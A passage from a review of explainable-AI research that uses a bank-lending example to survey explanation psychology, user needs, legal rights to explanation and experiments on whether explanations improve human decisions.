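Selecting only some of the causes can mislead people even when everyone is honest. A letter that gave Applicant B only the most abnormal cause would leave out one of the two obstacles, as the rule trace did. People also do not always like short explanations. When Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations that came with song recommendations, people understood the system best if the explanations were accurate and covered all the causes, although these took more effort. Accurate explanations that left causes out were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

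The psychology of explanation can also be used to persuade people. Miller suggests that when the goal is trust, an explanation that is less likely to be true but more convincing may sometimes be better, and acknowledges that the explainer's goal then differs from the listener's. A bank that followed this advice could make applicants more content but less able to spot a mistake. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) proposes judging explanations by what people learn from them, since explanations that teach do not always satisfy, and simple, satisfying ones can produce unwarranted trust.

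### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with everyday objects such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants rated how well they understood each object on a scale from 1 to 7, then wrote a step-by-step account of how some of the objects worked. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain.

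Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and other researchers have since found it for social topics such as the effects of government policies. Its cause is disputed. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they know anything they could easily look up or ask an AI about. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) adds that scientists' understanding may have similar gaps, and science works anyway. Such gaps are therefore not always a problem, but people who have to decide whether to trust a model need to know what they don't understand about it.

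*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in a lending task. Participants without much technical knowledge saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and red or blue shading for the SHAP values. Following Miller's advice, the design left out very small effects and let users compare applicants or invent one and see the prediction. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online.

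| Average self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing explanations | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The moderated group had answered an average of 2.85 of the eight prediction questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The online group finished less confident than it had been before seeing any explanations.

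Some of the fall may be due to disappointment with a low test score, since writing an explanation made no significant difference online. The test was also demanding, because participants had to work out the model's general behaviour from explanations of single cases. The study did not fully test Miller's ideas, because people could use the table to make comparisons but could not ask about a foil of their own. It does show that people can remain overconfident after using an interface that follows his guidelines.

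Other studies also distinguish how informed people feel from how much they understand. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature importance, and not detailed enough, although researchers often praise counterfactuals for their simplicity. Participants understood the explicit content of the explanations they found easiest well, but understood the unstated implications poorly. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports mixed results for interactive explanations. It also cites evidence that novices gain less from explanations than experts do, and are more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

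More recent work tries to correct the wrong inferences people draw from explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews evidence that users generalize from explanations of single decisions and read more into heat maps than the maps support. It proposes guiding users through conversation. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) starts by listing what an explanation specifies and what it leaves open, so that a further explanation can complement it. For example, A's letter could add that approval also depends on keeping the present income and job.

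### Evidence instead of recommendations

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, criticized a common use of the contrastive explanations he had promoted. A system that recommends one option and explains why the others are worse gives people only the case for its own answer. It doesn't help someone who disagrees develop the alternative.

Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you the right decision and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other option you raise. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence, and calls this evaluative AI. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. But people may feel differently when they have work to do. In an experiment Miller cites, participants least liked the designs that made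 them think before accepting a recommendation.

Miller's main example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way. He draws on Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who did best settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

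One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence:

weight = log [P(observation if the hypothesis is true) / P(observation if it is false)]

Suppose 60% of borrowers who default have high debt, compared with 20% of those who repay. High debt then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.10, in favour of default. If 40% of defaulters and 80% of repayers have a steady job, A's job has a weight of −0.69. If the figures for a good income are 50% and 75%, A's income has a weight of −0.41. If the three facts are independent within each group, their weights add up to zero, so A is exactly as risky as the average borrower. A loan officer could see from the weights how close the case is, but not from a recommendation to refuse alone. However, these weights are statistics, and according to Miller's third finding, people will want to know the causes behind them.

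Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a system based on weight of evidence. People made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations or explanations alone. They also relied on it less, though they were slightly more likely to under-rely on it than on recommendations. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies weight of evidence to visual concepts in pictures of skin lesions.

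Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing it takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, considers the effort worthwhile when the stakes are high enough and the person responsible has time to explore the options. Selecting which diagnoses to highlight is still a judgement, and if the tool wrongly leaves out melanoma, a busy doctor may never ask for the evidence.

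Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers, such as many lending decisions. Evaluative AI is also meant for the decision-maker. It could help a loan officer reconsider Applicant A's case, but A would still need a letter giving the reason for the result.

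## What do different users need, and do the methods supply it?

A bank that uses a neural network to help make lending decisions has to explain the network to four groups of people. Developers build and repair it, loan officers use its recommendations, and applicants are affected by the resulting decisions. Auditors, who may work for the bank or for a regulator, check whether the bank should be using the network. Each group asks different questions, but most explanations have gone to developers.

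### Questions and the methods that answer them

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as the answer to a question and sort users' questions into nine categories. A later guide by Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, matches the categories to methods. For the bank, the categories and methods might look like this:

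| Category | Example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the network decide in general? | Extracted rules, a decision tree, overall feature scores |
| Why | Why did it refuse Applicant A? | LIME, SHAP, anchors, similar cases |
| Why not | Why did it not approve A? | Counterfactuals, typical approved cases |
| How to be that | What would A have to change? | Counterfactuals |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the decision? | Anchors |
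| What if | What if A's debt were lower? | Running the network again, charts of one input's effect |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures, estimates of uncertainty |
| Data | Which applicants did it learn from? | Documentation |
| Output | What should I do with this score? | Documentation |

In interviews based on the categories, 20 designers of AI products at IBM reported what their users asked. Of 170 questions, 124 fitted a category. Many of the others concerned a single product, but some revealed gaps in the methods. For example, users asked how a system had changed, which A would want to know if the bank had approved the same application last year.

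Professionals mostly asked "why" and "why not", usually after a surprising result. The designers complained that the available methods answered only "why". One said LIME could show that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would do better. The reason for a result also affects what professionals do next. A supply-chain manager can do nothing about a delay caused by the weather, but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call.

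The 2021 study collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting medical emergencies. One participant asked what she could change in a patient's care and what had worked for similar patients. She also asked about the model and its training data, so that she would know when to rely on her own experience instead.

People responsible for quality control wanted to know about the training data and the model's general logic, which are also natural concerns for an auditor. "What if" questions resembled how data scientists already debug models. Performance figures ranked near the bottom, partly because users cannot tell from an accuracy score whether a system is good enough for their task.

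Questions about how to get a different result also ranked low. That ranking is weak evidence about loan applicants, because the products mainly supported professionals and the designers were speaking on their users' behalf. "What would I have to change?" may be the most important question for an applicant the bank has just turned down.

### Who gets explanations in practice

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Engineers were the most common audience for explanations and mainly used them to check models before release. Feature attribution was the most common method, usually with Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying a global method.

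Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of explanation methods. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people affected by the decisions. Even the one that used counterfactuals, for a model of access to Medicare, served engineers.

The interviews suggest several reasons. Explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding, partly because models had learned patterns with no causal basis, and engineers wanted to resolve these conflicts first. Some methods were too slow to run on demand, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations might have allowed outsiders to reconstruct private data. Many organisations also had not decided what they wanted explanations for.

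Auditors had more specific requirements. Data scientists in finance said every model had to pass an internal audit, and they wanted to test how much small input changes affected the output. A sudden jump can reveal an unstable model. Testing for this directly requires running the model on altered inputs rather than computing an attribution for one applicant.

Most of the organisations that used explanation tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in transparency than most organisations. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) reports a similar conclusion from a workshop held with the same non-profit.

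### Even data scientists misread the tools

Developers should be the easiest group to serve, since they know how models work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They gave each participant a model that predicted income from census data, and either SHAP explanations or the charts of an additive model.

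The researchers had planted four faults in the data. In one, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as software sometimes does when values are missing. This produced a spike in the predictions at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence and decided that this made sense. Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

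Participants noticed the four faults in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though the researchers counted any expression of doubt as noticing. They did better on two broader issues, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, and noticed an average of 2.5 of the six issues overall. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and freely available.

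Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, as they should have. But they rated the explanations as no less reasonable, and they did not differ significantly from the others in how ready they thought the model was for use.

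Participants who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than other participants read the SHAP charts. This result supports the case for readable models, although the two tools explained different models. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused explanation tools or trusted them too much.

The 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that practice is still informal. Many respondents chose methods for convenience, and many did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Fifteen of the 34 researchers and practitioners (44.1%) had trouble explaining results to end users, and only four had tested their explanations in a user study.

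Respondents' goals also differed from those of people subject to decisions. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model, but only three mentioned complying with regulations.

Even so, 76.5% said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about tools they misunderstand.

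### What the law requires

People subject to automated decisions have some legal rights to an explanation. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was nevertheless good.

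The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles a person whose credit is assessed automatically to an explanation. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that companies must describe the "procedures and principles" behind such decisions concisely and intelligibly.

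A company would not meet this standard by handing over its algorithm. The CJEU suggested that the company could instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine the material in private, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes.

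The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Credit applicants probably cannot rely on this right before then.

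In the United States, Regulation B requires the principal reasons in a credit refusal notice to be specific. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

Suppose the bank sent Applicant A the earlier attributions: 3 for income, 2 for the job and −3 for debt, compared with an applicant who has none of the three. The list would identify the reason needed for a US notice, because debt is the only negative item. It would be less adequate under the European standard, because A could not tell whether lower debt would have led to approval, or what the bank's records say about the debt. The bank could supply most of what is missing in one sentence: "Our records show that you have high debt, and we would have approved the loan without it."

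The list would be more misleading for Applicant B, who has a good income, high debt and no steady job. B's attributions are 2 for income, 0 for the job and −3 for debt. The job gets zero because neither B nor the baseline applicant has one. A notice based on the list would therefore mention only debt, even though lacking a steady job is enough for a refusal on its own. If the bank compared B with the only kind of applicant it approves, the job and debt would each get −3 and the notice would include both.

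### Finding out what people need

Teams can look for these gaps before they choose a method. Under the 2021 guide by Liao and colleagues, a team starts with users' questions, groups and ranks them, works with engineers to match them to methods, and then tests designs against what users said they wanted. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues reviewed research on presenting explanations and built HERMES, a platform to guide designers (*Explanation User Interfaces*, 2025).

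Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that people tend to say yes when asked whether they want an explanation, because they see no reason not to. This is a drawback of asking them directly, and giving them a specific situation to react to may help.

A use-case table lists, step by step, what a user does and how the system responds. In the preprint *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) tested such tables with 13 employees of a German electricity network company. The employees read 12 tables, six for Microsoft Teams and six for Envilio, a program for designing electrical grids, and noted anything they wanted explained.

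Of the 153 requests for explanation, 67 concerned the system's behaviour, 52 how to use it, 23 specialist terms or knowledge, 10 privacy and security, and one the interface. Envilio, which the company had recently introduced, accounted for 105 of the requests. Two researchers classified the notes independently and agreed on 76% of them, so most were reasonably clear.

The study shows that people can say what they want explained without seeing a working system, so a bank could try the method with applicants before building anything. But Burgath and colleagues did not check whether the same needs arose when people used the software. Nearly all the participants had technical qualifications, so loan applicants might find the tables harder to follow.

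Someone then has to turn each need into a requirement that developers can build and test. For example, a tester can check "After a refusal, the system shall show which recorded values would have to change for approval", but "The system shall be transparent" is too vague to test.

Obaidi and colleagues drew up a guideline with ten properties of a good requirement, based on published research, three interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. They built it into a tool that uses a language model to draft requirements and check them against the guideline. Six requirements engineers worked 23.5% faster with the tool, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Eighteen developers found no significant difference in quality between these requirements and ones written by hand. Nobody tested whether the resulting explanations helped users.

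The guideline also allows changing the system so that people no longer need an explanation. For example, if applicants keep asking what "high debt" means, the bank could put the limit on the application form.

### Correcting what people wrongly infer

An explanation that answers one question well can still lead people to wrong conclusions about another. For *Explanation Navigator*, researchers interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. All nine could understand what an attribution list showed, but four also used it to predict what would happen if an input changed, which it could not show. One reasoned that the features with negative scores must be too low and needed to increase, which on A's list would mean taking on more debt.

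Participants made similar mistakes with other explanations. Seven assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual were those that mattered most in the original decision. Showing several explanations side by side did not reliably help, because people tended to stick with a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that just supplied the right explanation for each question did not reliably correct earlier mistakes either.

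The researchers therefore designed a chatbot that works in four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer it.
3. If it cannot, tell the user why.
4. Provide an explanation that can.

If A asked whether paying off the debt would be enough, the chatbot would explain that the attribution list cannot answer this, then provide a counterfactual. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but separate software calculates the explanation from the network. This reduces the risk that the language model will invent an explanation.

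The main experiment had 316 participants. Each saw either an attribution list or a set of charts showing how the score would change as one input varied. Some could also use the full chatbot or a version that stopped after step 3. Participants then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation".

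| Help during practice | Attribution list | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| A short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also provides a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbot users also did better on questions the explanations could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. Some of their advantage over the first group may have come from extra practice, since they had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Extra practice would not explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which spent similar amounts of time on the study.

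Even after using the full chatbot, people answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrongly, and the researchers tested them immediately after practice. An applicant who receives a single letter would have no practice. Most explanation interfaces are still static, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, so their users cannot ask follow-up questions. More than three-quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots could not be answered from the explanation in front of them.

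## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI system's advice. But in most experiments, adding explanations to the advice does little to make people's decisions more accurate. Exceptions include some recent trials with doctors and factory inspectors.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the research database Scopus. The titles or abstracts of 253 suggested that people had taken part in an evaluation. After reading these, they counted 128 papers with some form of human study, or 0.7% of the total.

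The true share is almost certainly higher. The 253 papers included only those that used a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so the search could miss an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 participants". In the same year, *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies.

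Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. Reviews of narrower collections give higher figures. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11% at machine-learning conferences, and *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) cites 22% from the review by Nauta and colleagues.

Many of the existing studies are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some evaluations consisted only of a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was "explainable". Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lacked features such as a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies with medical professionals and found that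 few tested their results for statistical significance.

### What the studies measure

Five outcomes are easy to confuse:

- Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation.
- Trust is how far they say they believe in the system, for example by rating the statement "I trust this AI's suggestions" from 1 to 5.
- Understanding is how well they grasp the model, which researchers can test by asking them to predict its outputs.
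- Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
- Decision accuracy is how often the person's final decision is right.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a model's prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight doesn't measure whether people are right to use the advice.

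Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 old applications for which the bank knows the right decision, and the network's advice is right in 80 of them. Explanations could have this effect:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 82 |

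The officer trusts the network more and accepts its advice more often, but makes two more mistakes. In general,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice the person accepts, and b is the share of wrong advice the person accepts. The explanations here raise a from 0.90 to 0.95 and b from 0.40 to 0.70. If the network were right 95% of the time, the same changes would raise the officer's accuracy from 88.5% to about 91.8%. The explanations would look successful, although the officer would do better still by always following the network.

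### Experiments with members of the public

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that people working with an AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of eight earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one of these studies, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

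Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. They paid bonuses for high accuracy, but workers on the review tasks could not earn one just by copying the AI. Groups of about 100 saw the AI's answer and confidence, with or without an explanation.

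On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced its answer reached 88%. Adding explanations brought no significant gain on any task, even when an expert wrote them. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception to this pattern, possibly because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes.

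Transparent models can have a similar drawback. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions.

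People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the mistake less than people who could not.

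Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimates first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants in their analysis looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient that most affected the carbohydrate content and picked a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some designs prompted people to think first, for example by making them wait for the suggestion.

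| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, prompting people to think improved their choices by 0.66 standard deviations, but they still did much worse than people without the AI. Their accuracy over all meals hardly changed, which suggests that they also rejected more good advice. The more people trusted the AI, the more likely they were to follow its wrong suggestions about the ingredient.

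Everyone who received suggestions in this experiment also received help interpreting them, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included a group that saw AI predictions without explanations. It found that the predictions generally improved decisions, but found no conclusive further improvement from adding explanations.

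Meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies, have had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions beyond AI predictions alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

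### Trials with professionals

Some results with professionals are more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

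Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The 7.2-point gain better measures what the reasoning added, but it is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points).

GPT-4 was also right more often when asked to reason step by step (80% of cases, against 75% without), so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They note that this check also removed cases in which the AI's help made a larger difference.

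They conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors, but their results for wrong advice barely support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. Those who saw the ranked list followed its first choice 80.0% of the time, so a list of alternatives did not make them more sceptical.

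Heat maps and similar visual explanations have had smaller effects in medicine. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

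*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7%, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a much larger effect in manufacturing. Heat maps reduced factory inspectors' median error rate fivefold compared with an AI that gave no explanation. An inspector can see whether the highlighted part of a product has a fault, but a highlighted area on a brain scan may be much harder to judge.

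The benefit of explanations may also depend on the user's experience. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. A hospital might therefore gain more from giving explanations to trainees than to senior staff, provided the trainees can recognise bad advice.

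Even with explanations, professionals do not always recognise when an AI is wrong. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a deliberately biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% said it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

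### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain advice in sentences suited to almost any reader, which should remove some of the difficulty people have with feature scores. Three studies from 2026 suggest that these explanations also make wrong advice easier to believe.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations led people to follow an AI's predictions more often but less selectively. Their decisions did not become meaningfully more accurate, even though the predictions were fairly accurate, and more persuasive explanations slowed them down.

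*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately by showing people the answer first. People were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many of them were still rejecting good advice. The study was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

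*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used an AI that was right only half the time. Participants could earn a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Both the model's reasoning and explanations written afterwards led people to accept more answers, including wrong ones. People's acceptance rate was closest to the AI's accuracy when they saw arguments both for and against its answer. Each condition had only 25 participants, so small differences between conditions are weak evidence.

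Developers can also train a model specifically to improve people's decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the task of telling whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The explanations did not give a verdict but suggested features to look for. The method has three steps:

1. Collect decisions from people who have seen both a text and an explanation. In this case, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions.
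2. Train a small model to predict how people will decide when they see a given text and explanation.
3. Train a language model to write explanations, rewarding each one with log P(a person decides correctly), as the small model predicts it.

With ordinary explanations from leading language models, the volunteers in the first step were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. In a later randomised experiment, people who saw the specially trained explanations were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, at least 8 percentage points more than any comparison group, including one that saw only the text. The same method raised accuracy to 61.7% when people had to identify a politician's party from a speech, over 10 points higher than with ordinary prompting.

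The experiment shows that the usual training goals do not automatically produce explanations that help people decide. However, the method needs cases with known answers, and its reward does not require explanations to be faithful to the model's reasoning. Shu and colleagues also note that language models are good at detecting AI-written text without human help. Someone who only wants the right answer might therefore do better to ask for the model's verdict.

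### When explanations help

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch. If the bank's system recommends refusing Applicant A and shows the loan officer the record of A's debt, the officer can quickly see whether the record is out of date or belongs to someone else. The officer couldn't check this if the system showed only a contribution of −3 for debt.

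Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, because people could check the AI's answer without them. On hard mazes, explanations that made mistakes easy to see reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. People were apparently deciding whether checking was worth the effort.

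In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who more often used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These correlations were small, and distrust may have led people to check the evidence, rather than the reverse. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

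Explanations can also show people similar past cases for comparison. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified a person's income from a table of facts, or a person's occupation from a short biography. Only explanations that showed examples improved overall performance, while those that highlighted important features did not.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Relevant explanations helped, but so did information about the AI's confidence and feedback on its performance. Three of the 11 still reported some over-reliance or related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or people were short of time.

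### Debugging and learning

A developer looking for a fault has a different task from a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 students with some machine-learning training trusted the classifier, and 12 suspected that it used snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

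This fault was easy to recognise once the explanations highlighted the snow. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested a wider range of faults. Participants mostly failed to identify defective models from heat maps, and relied on whether the predictions looked right. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists also missed most of the planted faults. These results suggest that explanations help with debugging mainly when the fault is visible and the developer already knows what a sensible explanation would look like.

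Explanations can also teach people to make better decisions later, without the AI. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) again used choices about nutrition. People who received both a recommendation and an explanation learned no more than people without AI help, but those who received only an explanation and had to decide for themselves did learn. The explanations that Shu and colleagues trained also left the decision to the reader, although their experiment measured immediate accuracy rather than learning.

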